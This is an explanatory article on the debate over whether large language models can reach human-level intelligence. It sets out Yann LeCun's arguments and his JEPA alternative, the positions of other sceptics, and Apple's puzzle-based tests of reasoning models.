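# Why some AI researchers doubt large language models that many of their users find valuable

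## What is disputed and who disputes it

Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies train them to predict text, and since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 people have used them to draft letters, write software and, lately, prove theorems. But several of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence regard them as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, the ability to learn and do the full range of tasks that people can. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach that level "complete BS" in an April 2026 lecture, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

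Seven months later the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised LLMs for years, called this "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but he added that it does not mean human-level intelligence has arrived.

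The two sides are often answering different questions, so they disagree less than their language suggests. Telling these questions apart requires knowing roughly how the systems work.

### How companies build and run a language model

An LLM reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability of coming next for every token in its vocabulary. After "The cat sat on the", a trained model might give "mat" 30%, "floor" 15% and "parliament" almost nothing. LeCun points out in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that this is feasible because the number of possible words is finite.

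A language model is trained on an enormous body of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and computes a penalty, −log p(next token | all earlier tokens). The penalty is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The program then adjusts the model's billions of parameters so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller. The model learns whatever regularities help it predict the next token, without anyone programming in grammar or geography. To produce text, it draws a token from its probabilities, adds that token to the sequence and runs again.

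This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text but does not yet answer requests. Companies therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on human ratings. People compare several of the model's outputs, and the training adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the preferred ones more likely. For programs and mathematical proofs, a computer can do the rating by running the code against a set of tests or checking the proof line by line, and the training reinforces whatever passes. Researchers call such fields verifiable domains. They include formal mathematics and much of programming, but not contract negotiation.

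Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks matters to the dispute because it changes the goal of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of text that people wrote, while reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass a check, even if no person has ever written them. "It only predicts the next token" still correctly describes how a model produces its output, but it has for some time been an incomplete description of what training rewards.

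Much of this later training goes into reasoning models, LLMs that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps are ordinary tokens, but they let the model try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Some systems also generate many candidate answers, and a second network picks the best. LeCun describes this arrangement too, and says that systems using it "are no longer pure LLMs".

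An agent is an LLM that works in a loop with tools. A coding agent opens a file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again, perhaps for hours. Software called the harness passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the results and stores notes. Most of it is conventional code. After the source of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leaked, Marcus pointed out in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that one 3,167-line component consisted largely of nested if-then rules with 486 branch points.

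A model's score can depend greatly on its harness. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Scores and users' stories therefore describe a model together with a harness, but people who argue over what "LLMs" can do sometimes have only one of the two in mind.

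### Three questions under one quarrel

One dispute is whether the models save people time or money now. This can be measured by timing work and checking accounts, and the answer can differ between a programmer and a tax adviser, or between a user who pays for a subscription and an investor who pays for the data centre.

(b) Do they solve problems unlike those in their training data? Researchers call this generalisation. Generalisation is hard to establish because people outside the companies seldom know what the training data contained.

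(c) No current measurement settles whether this method can reach human-level intelligence. Any answer is a forecast about a research programme, and it depends on whether "this method" means pretraining alone or also includes reinforcement learning, the search among candidates and the harness.

A language model's usefulness, its ability to generalise and its ability to help with physical tasks are only loosely connected. A model can be very valuable while generalising poorly, because much paid work resembles work that somebody has done before. It could also generalise well in mathematics and be no help to a robot in a kitchen.

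LeCun distinguishes usefulness from human-level intelligence. On whether today's models are useful, he told Annelies Gamble in *AI for the Real World*: "Is there a market for them? Yes." On whether they will take us to human-level intelligence or something similar, he said "Absolutely no." He thinks LLMs work very well in coding and mathematics, where reasoning is more or less the manipulation of symbols. He does not think this extends to everyday common sense and planning, because he holds that a system trained on text has no model of the physical world. He also doubts that LLMs generalise well. He told Manyika that companies can train a model on the common questions, but that there is always a long tail of others where "you get nonsense".

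LeCun accepts that LLMs are useful, including for programming, so a programmer who tells him that Claude Code saved a week of work is not contradicting him. He disagrees with those who forecast that the same line of work will lead to human-level systems. A report by the news agency AFP, published in Fortune (2025), set his view beside two such forecasts. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that systems pointing towards that goal "are coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that it might arrive as early as 2026. Both sides have money at stake. Forecasts like these help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending on computers, while LeCun's start-up AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative to LLMs.

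### Where the main sceptics stand

"Sceptic" here means someone who doubts that LLMs generalise well or can lead to human-level intelligence, whether or not they find LLMs useful. The table summarises the positions of eight prominent sceptics, counting one pair of co-authors as one.

| Sceptic | Useful now? | Solves problems unlike its training data? | Can the method reach human level? | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
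| Yann LeCun | Yes | Poorly, outside coding and mathematics | No | 2026 |
| Gary Marcus | For coding, yes; returns overall too low | Best in verifiable domains; robustness unknown | Not by scaling LLMs alone | November 2026 |
| François Chollet | Not what he contests | To some degree, since late 2024 | Not by pretraining alone | 2025 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Yes, with care | Partly; high scores can hide shortcuts | Unsettled; the goal is ill defined | 2025 |
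| Subbarao Kambhampati | Yes, if something else checks the output | Not dependably | Seldom his subject | 2025 |
| Richard Sutton | Not what he contests | Doubtful | No | September 2025 |
| Emily Bender | Largely no | No | No; the goal itself is hype | 2025 |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Yes, but gains spread slowly | Partly; test scores flatter the models | Human level is not a useful milestone | 2025 |

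Six of the eight rows are based on statements made in 2025, before the mathematical proofs of 2026, so some of these people may have changed their views since.

In April 2026, Marcus called Claude Code the biggest advance in AI since the LLM itself. In September, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called OpenAI's new model "pretty impressive", though he expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world and thought its robustness was the key unknown. Yet in November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he was again writing about unreliable models, weak returns and elusive profits, while admitting that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. These statements are compatible, because a tool can save its users time and still lose money for the firms that built it.

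Marcus still credits the tools' improvement to the hand-written rules around the network, and so counts Claude Code as a success for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. The leaked code shows that the product is more than a network, but not how much of the improvement came from the rules. Measuring that would require changing the harness while keeping the model fixed, or the reverse. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from the same model in different harnesses, and the harness made a difference of 37 points. But the software author Martin Fowler, describing what changed for programmers in *November Inflection* (2026), points to the release of a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, working in the Claude Code harness. Both parts seem to matter, and anyone who includes the harness in "the LLM approach" will count the same product as evidence against Marcus.

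Chollet's objection is narrower than LeCun's. He designed the ARC-AGI tests to show whether a system can adapt to unfamiliar problems, and he accepted the result when a reasoning model did well on the first version. In a January 2025 post quoted on Willison's weblog, he wrote that passing shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", though it reveals little about how close a system is to a human. Later that year, Chollet (2025) claimed in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". This claim leaves open what reinforcement learning and search might add.

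Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, reaches the same conclusion as LeCun with a different argument. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that LLMs learn to imitate what people say, but have no goal in the world and cannot keep learning from the results of their actions. This surprised some listeners, because supporters of ever larger models often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods using more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Sutton thinks LLMs rely too heavily on human knowledge, in the form of human text.

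Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, and Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, are mostly concerned with how to tell whether a model has reasoned. Mitchell objects that a model can get the right answer by a shortcut that fails on the next problem. Kambhampati wants an outside program to verify whatever an LLM proposes. He was one of three chairs of the reasoning chapter in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which describes LLM reasoning as remarkable but merely plausible, with no guarantee of correctness.

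Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, comes closest to denying that the models are useful at all. She, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the dispute's best-known phrase, "stochastic parrots", in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They wrote that an LLM stitches together sequences of words according to how such sequences combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". The paper came out before ChatGPT, and much of it is about the environmental cost of large models and the biases in their data, but the phrase soon came to stand for a cruder idea, that LLMs can only shuffle what they have read. When news of Alpöge's proof broke, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced it under the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He had to add a note that the title was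 ironic, because people on social media were scolding him for insulting the models. Such a proof makes the cruder idea very hard to defend. It does not directly test Bender's own claim that the models have no access to meaning, which is a thesis about language, even though a machine can check the proof.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, hardly belong in the same list, because they disagree mainly with people who forecast sudden upheaval. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish progress in methods from building products, and both from getting organisations to change how they work, which they expect to take decades. On this view, a laboratory could double the ability of its models in a year with little effect on the economy. They could still hold this view if they were wrong about everything LLMs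 can do.

### What researchers in general think

The figure sceptics cite most comes from a survey for the same AAAI report, published in March 2025. The Decoder reported that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield artificial general intelligence, the term most authors use for human-level intelligence.

Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a company, and about a fifth were students, so the people who build the largest models were a minority. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% may well be a share of only some of the 475. People with strong views on a topic are probably more likely to choose it. The question also covered current AI approaches in general,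 not only LLMs. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level, which fits Marcus's position better than LeCun's.

The larger problem is that these answers predate the spread of coding agents and the proofs of 2026, so they are poor evidence of what the same people think now. The US Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts in 2026, but its findings concern governance and the growing power of AI laboratories, not scaling.

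People who doubt the future of LLMs may still use them. One reader who commented under Marcus's article on Claude Code called the tool magical from a programmer's point of view but said it still has no understanding of what it is doing. Fowler wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming, and his account is consistent with LeCun's forecast. Programmers are divided over how well the agents work. Some researchers use LLMs to argue for other approaches. Case and Danger built a puzzle-solving program with no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, to show what deep learning is missing. Claude helped them with the code and the research.

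## Yann LeCun's argument that text prediction cannot reach human-level intelligence

LeCun gives three main reasons for thinking that text prediction cannot reach human-level intelligence. He argues that errors pile up as a model writes, that text contains too little of what people learn from, and that a system that predicts words does not learn a model of the physical world that it could use to plan. The first is an arithmetic argument whose premises fail for most of the systems that people now use for serious work. The second rests on numbers that LeCun has revised tenfold. He has started a company to prove the third, which is partly why it is the most interesting.

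### Errors that accumulate

Researchers call LLMs autoregressive because each token they produce becomes input for the next. LeCun pictures the correct answers to a question as a tree, with a branch for every acceptable next token. Let e be the probability that a token leaves the tree. If e is the same at every step, errors are independent, and nothing later can repair them, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. In posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but "cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He concluded that LLMs would have to stop being autoregressive.

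If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong (e = 0.01) and an answer is 1,000 tokens long (n = 1,000), the chance that the answer is correct is 0.99^1,000, which is about 0.00004, or one in 23,000. With a lower e, the chance still falls toward zero, but over more tokens. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that it halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1%, and about every 700 when e is 0.1%.

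If a check catches 99% of the errors and makes the model try again, about one token in 10,000 is still wrong. The same formula then gives a success rate of 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%, up from almost nothing, because most errors have become reversible.

Code is checked in pieces larger than a single token, and this also works. Suppose the 1,000 tokens form ten functions of 100 tokens, each with a reliable test. With e still at 0.01, the model gets a function right 37% of the time, so it needs an average of 2.7 attempts per function, or 27 for all ten. If it can test only the finished program, it needs an average of about 23,000 attempts at the whole program. A coding agent that runs the tests after each edit is in the same situation as the model that tests each function.

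A model can also notice its own mistake and go back, as reasoning models often do. Miranda suggests describing this as a process with two states, on track and off track. If the model leaves the track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, the chance of being on track eventually settles at r/(r + e). For e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is about 0.91, and it stays there as the answer gets longer. Miranda proposes fitting this model and LeCun's to real runs, but has not reported a result. Some theorists keep LeCun's premise that errors cannot be undone. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and the right one in a way that later tokens can never reduce, so a proof with an error on page two gets no credit for correcting it on page three.

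The independence premise is also weak, though dropping it does not always help the model. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the risk of error comes from a few tokens, such as a factual claim or a logical connective, while syntax and context largely determine the rest. It cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If only 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are risky, and each has a 1% chance of error, the answer is correct about 40% of the time. But if the share of risky tokens stayed at 9%, the chance of a correct answer would still fall exponentially with length, just more slowly. Avoiding exponential decay requires the number of risky tokens to grow more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues assume but have not fitted to data.

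Errors can also make further errors more likely. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long step-by-step outputs, extrapolated from models' accuracy at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, assuming a constant error rate. At greater lengths, most models did worse than the extrapolation. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar on repetitive tasks, where the error rate per step rose with sequence length until accuracy dropped sharply. So for a single long output from a model of that period, LeCun's formula, if anything, underestimated how much accuracy would fall.

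Agents are the better test because people now use them for long work. Coding agents complete jobs that would take a programmer a day, and these can easily run to 100,000 tokens. If errors were irreversible, an agent that succeeded half the time at that length would need an error rate of about seven per million tokens. Agents much more likely make many errors and fix them as they go.

The formula still partly applies where checks are poor. If a check catches only half the errors, the 1,000-token answer still has a success rate below 1%. In a long market analysis, which no machine can easily check, an early mistake may go uncorrected. Even there, text that departs from what was expected is not necessarily wrong. In the LessWrong discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, one commenter accepts that generated text drifts away from the training data but denies that it must therefore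 become false or incoherent. A new proof, for example, can be correct even though it is unlike anything in the training data.

LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that the independence of errors is a strong assumption, as *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out. Yet he still wrote that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" in his slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. His more recent objection is better. In his conversation with Manyika, he calls picking the best of many candidate answers a very primitive form of search. He thinks a machine should search among abstract representations of a problem, as he believes people do, rather than among strings of words. Whether that is necessary is an empirical question that (1 − e)^n does not help answer.

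### What a four-year-old has seen

The second argument compares the text used to train an LLM with the visual data a young child takes in. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports the version LeCun gave in November 2026. In this version, a typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, close to all the public text on the internet, or 60 to 90 terabytes at 3 bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes. LeCun rounds both figures to 100 terabytes, so by his estimate a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. He infers that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

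In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, LeCun counted 10 trillion tokens of training text at 2 bytes each and put the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second, which gave a child about 50 times as much data as a language model. Since then, training sets have grown and he has cut his estimate for the nerve to a tenth, so the child's total is now less than twice the model's. His conclusion has not changed, so it can't depend much on the ratio. The comparison does show that a model trained on a huge amount of text hasn't necessarily had vastly more to learn from than a child, even though LeCun estimates that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens.

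However, a dataset with more bytes does not necessarily contain more to learn. Four years of video of a blank wall could fill 115 terabytes and contain nothing to learn, while a few kilobytes of a physics textbook summarise centuries of observation. The podcaster Lex Fridman made a similar point to LeCun, saying that language is already highly compressed. LeCun agreed, but said that the compression is the problem. These models learn by predicting one part of their data from another, which only works if the parts are related. Video is full of such redundancy, since objects persist from frame to frame and fall when nothing holds them up. Text has much less, so the models find less structure in each byte.

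This is a good reason to expect video to be useful training data. But it no longer relies on the byte count, because video of a blank wall is as redundant as data can be and a model could learn little from it. The relevant quantity is something like learnable structure, and LeCun has no measurement of it for text or video.

Blind children are a harder case for LeCun's optic-nerve figure, because they receive no visual data and still learn to talk, reason, plan and find their way around. His wider position can accommodate them, since they touch things, move and hear what happens. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which might even be simulated. But if a simulated environment counts, it is less clear that LLMs have no grounding at all. A coding agent acts on a computer and gets the results back, though this is a very narrow world compared with a kitchen.

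The literal conclusion, about training on text alone, also no longer describes the leading models, which train on images as well. In 2024 LeCun called the vision extensions of LLMs "basically hacks". Developers train a separate network to turn an image into vectors resembling tokens and feed these to the language model. In his view, language serves as a crutch for a vision system that has not learned how the world behaves. He therefore objects more to the method of learning than to the amount of data, and he proposes a different method.

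### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative starts from what he calls a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action that one imagines taking, according to Brown University's account of his April lecture. A machine with such a model can plan by predicting where a sequence of actions leads, measuring how far that is from the goal, and changing the actions to reduce the distance. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, using equations that people wrote down. LeCun wants the machine to learn the equivalent of those equations by observation.

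LeCun says that he and his colleagues at Meta tried for about ten years to train networks to predict the next frame of a video, as language models predict the next token of a text, and that this failed. A language model can give each token in its vocabulary a probability, but there are far too many possible frames to do the same for video. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of the detail is also unpredictable in principle. If a camera pans across a room, a good model might predict that there will be a wall, but not the painting on it or the texture of the carpet. A network that must predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on details it cannot predict.

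LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids this by changing what the network has to predict. For video, training goes roughly like this:

1. Take a clip, y, and make a damaged copy, x, for example by masking the same region in 16 successive frames.
2. Pass both through an encoder, f, a network that turns each clip into a list of numbers called its representation.
3. Pass f(x) to a second network, the predictor p, which outputs a guess at f(y).
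4. Adjust the networks to shrink the difference between the two, ‖p(f(x)) − f(y)‖².

A network that reconstructs pixels would instead minimize the difference between its output and every pixel of y. In a JEPA, the encoder can leave out whatever the predictor cannot predict. In LeCun's example of a windy street, the representation should record that the leaves are moving but omit the path of each leaf.

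This freedom creates a problem, because the encoder can give every clip the same representation. Prediction is then perfect, but the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs aims to prevent it. Older methods also train on pairs of images known to be different and push their representations apart. Some newer ones train only one of the two encoder branches directly, or require the numbers in the representation to vary across the data and be uncorrelated.

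To become a world model, the predictor also needs an action as input. For example, given a dashboard camera's view and a 10-degree turn of the steering wheel, it would predict the representation of the view a moment later. LeCun does not think language needs any of this, because words are already abstract and leave out most of the unpredictable detail. He therefore expects LLMs to do better at mathematics than at housework.

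The evidence that JEPAs work is encouraging but thin. In 2024 LeCun reported that a simple classifier could identify the action in a clip from the representations produced by V-JEPA, the video version. He also had preliminary signs that V-JEPA could distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. At a Paris conference in July 2026 he said that the models can already flag impossible events, but French Tech Journal's report of the talk, *LeCun at RAISE*, gives no figures. The most direct test of planning came from Meta, in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Using the model, arms in laboratories new to it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of trials.

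Clearing a dinner table takes many actions in the right order. People plan such tasks at several levels and fill in the details as they go. To travel from his New York office to Paris, for example, LeCun has to get to the airport, which means finding a taxi, which means standing up from his chair. He acknowledged in 2024 that nobody knows how to train a system to learn the right levels by itself.

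LeCun also has a financial interest in the answer. He told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in seed funding. The company hopes to sell to industry, for uses such as running power plants and pharmaceutical production, and its case to investors is much weaker if LLMs turn out to be enough. LeCun held these views long before he had a company, so the money doesn't explain them, but it is a reason to give more weight to his published measurements than to what he says on stage.

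### The model that beat one 660 times larger

The measurement that attracted the most attention appeared on 29 October 2026. The French site Numerama presented it as possible proof that an LLM's size does not determine its quality. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, wrote that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times larger. That claim is much broader than what Balestriero and LeCun (2026) measured in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*.

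They compared text models with DINOv2, an image model trained on photographs without captions. DINOv2 turned each of 1,024 captioned images into a list of numbers that gives its position in a space where similar images lie close together, and a text model did the same for the captions. For each image-caption pair, they listed the ten nearest images and the ten nearest captions and counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. If the two spaces were unrelated, the average would be about 0.1 out of ten. It was 1.54 for Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM with 72 billion parameters, and 1.84 for their own JEPA, which has 109 million parameters and was trained only on text.

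By this one measure, captions of similar-looking scenes lie closer together in the small model, though neither model matches DINOv2 closely. The test does not involve planning or predicting what happens when someone tips a cup. Balestriero and LeCun note that their theory does not cover JEPAs used as world models, in which a learned predictor takes an action into account.

The small model's advantage comes from its training pairs. It learned to give similar representations to texts that described the same image, which encouraged it to ignore the wording and represent the scene. Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction is a kind of JEPA with worse pairs, each made up of a passage and its continuation. These share an author's style as well as a subject, so the model uses part of its capacity to represent style. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, in an idealised world, encoders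 trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if the pairs in both connect the same states of the world. This happens because both encoders are then solving the same problem in different coordinates.

The comparison with LLMs is imperfect because visual information got into the supposedly text-only training. The training requires knowing which texts describe the same image, and a program that looks at images had written two of the three texts for each one. In a smaller run without that program's captions, the score fell from 1.07 shared items to 0.60. The LLMs in the comparison were also about two years old. A fairer comparison is with a next-token model of the same size, trained on the same texts. That model reached only 1.11 after 900 million samples, while the JEPA reached 1.09 after 21.6 million samples from the same collection, about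 42 times fewer.

*Platonic Reasoning* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026), a follow-up from November, removes the image captions but uses a language model. An LLM wrote a new description of the scene each passage of text suggested, and the JEPA learned from these descriptions. Trained on Wikipedia alone, a 109-million-parameter model then agreed with DINOv2 better than LLMs of up to 284 billion parameters. This would hardly have worked if the LLM that wrote the descriptions had no usable information about what scenes contain.

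They then used the method to answer open questions about physical simulations. An encoder trained on simulations processed the raw data, the small JEPA found matching descriptions, and an ordinary LLM wrote the answers. With only ten labelled examples, the system scored 66.2, compared with 51.3 for vision-language models trained on the same ten. When they substituted random descriptions, the score dropped to 36.4, so the system was using the data. On photographs and sounds, models built for those inputs still did better. If the approach develops this way, LLMs will be one of its components.

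The October paper calls next-token prediction "a remarkably inefficient route" to representations shared between text and images. This is a much weaker claim than the one LeCun makes in interviews, that text prediction will "never" reach human-level intelligence. Inefficiency makes training expensive, but more money and better training can partly overcome it, and the paper accepts that LLMs agree more with vision models as they grow.

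### Whether language models form world models anyway

LeCun told Fridman that one "most probably" can't build a world model by predicting words. Researchers have tested this by training small networks of the same type as LLMs on sequences from a world whose true state they know. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. So predicting a sequence can lead a network to build a model of what produced it, at least when the world is tiny and the sequence fully determines its state.

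Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, got a less favorable result with networks trained on New York taxi routes. The networks nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by those directions contained streets that do not exist, and the networks did much worse when forced to take detours. Someone who asked only for ordinary routes would never have noticed this kind of failure, which is what one would expect from LeCun's remark about the long tail of questions.

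Neither network was anything like a current LLM, but the performance of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is more recent evidence that LLMs can work out how a new environment behaves. LeCun looks wrong on the narrow point that predicting sequences gives a network no model of what produces them. But these experiments are far from showing that such models are complete and reliable enough to plan with in a physical setting, so he could still be right about that.

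### Household robots and driverless cars

LeCun's favourite evidence is how quickly people learn physical tasks. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher after being shown once. LLMs pass the bar exam, but there are no domestic robots that do these chores and no "level-five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. He repeated the point in July 2026, adding that LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensors.

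LeCun's example of cars is now weaker in one respect, because machines can drive well in some areas. By November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was giving more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million miles without a driver, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, by the company's own analysis, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo only operates in areas it has chosen, so this is still not level five.

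Waymo's trouble that month fits his view better. California barred its cars from freeways on 11 November after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The company said nobody was hurt. Most teenagers would understand what a row of police cars across the road means without any practice. They would also have needed far less driving to reach that point than Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009.

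The larger problem with this example is that Waymo's cars rely on cameras, radar and laser sensors and learn from driving, rather than predicting text. Their success therefore does not show that an LLM could drive, and it does not support JEPA either, unless Waymo's method turns out to resemble it. At most, it suggests that with enough engineering and a limited area to work in, a machine can handle a demanding physical task without the general understanding LeCun thinks is missing.

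Household robots remain a stronger example for LeCun than self-driving cars, because no home robot has a record comparable to Waymo's. But a robot that can't load a dishwasher may lack good hands, a sense of touch or an affordable price, as well as a world model. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare a JEPA with an LLM-based system on the same robot, with the same hours of practice.

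## Apple's puzzle tests of reasoning models

LeCun expects LLMs to do best where reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. Researchers at Apple tested them on such problems in two papers, and the models failed even there.

The earlier paper, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024), tested models on school arithmetic. It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A pupil who can solve one version of a question can solve them all, but the models' accuracy varied from one set of versions to the next. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical new set, which suggests that some of the originals had leaked into their training data. For GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, the drop was negligible.

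Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. With clauses like this, accuracy fell most in a small model called Phi-3-mini, by more than 65%, and the reasoning model o1-preview also did significantly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that LLMs match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. School problems rarely mention a number that the answer doesn't need, so a model trained on them may well learn to use every number it finds.

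### Four puzzles with adjustable difficulty

It is hard to make word problems harder in small, known steps. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, therefore switched to four puzzles whose size they could set:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** A stack of n discs has to move from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disc moves at a time, and a larger disc may never lie on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
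- **Checker Jumping.** Rows of n red and n blue checkers, with one gap between them, have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards. This takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings.
- **Blocks World.** Lettered blocks have to end up in a given order, and only the top block of a stack can move. The number of moves grows roughly in line with the number of blocks.

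Apple's researchers gave these puzzles to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without written reasoning, and to OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had no tools, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. For each puzzle size, the researchers collected 25 answers per model and replayed the moves in a simulator, marking an answer wrong if it contained any illegal move.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without written reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. At medium sizes, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near that size they began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was most pronounced in o3-mini.

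The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes when the researchers added pseudocode for solving Hanoi and Checker Jumping to the prompt. This surprised the researchers because following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one. That reasoning holds for Hanoi, where the pseudocode determines every move. But the Checker Jumping pseudocode describes a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to do most of the work of finding the solution.

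### Too many moves to write down?

To solve the Tower of Hanoi with n discs, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disc to the target peg, then the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. At ten tokens a move, the list for fifteen discs takes more than 300,000 tokens, about five times the models' output limit.

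Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued on these grounds that the test measured the models' ability to type out long answers instead of their reasoning. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) In a replication posted on Twitter, a model stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the fifteen-disc Tower of Hanoi, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

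But most of the failures happened well below the token limit. A budget of 64,000 tokens has room for the 4,095 moves of twelve discs, and eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens, yet the models began to collapse at seven or eight. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. However, stopping early would not introduce illegal moves, and Shojaee and colleagues typically found the first wrong move around the 40th of 255 for eight discs, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 for ten. They have since dropped the puzzles with more than twelve discs, but the collapse still begins at seven or eight.

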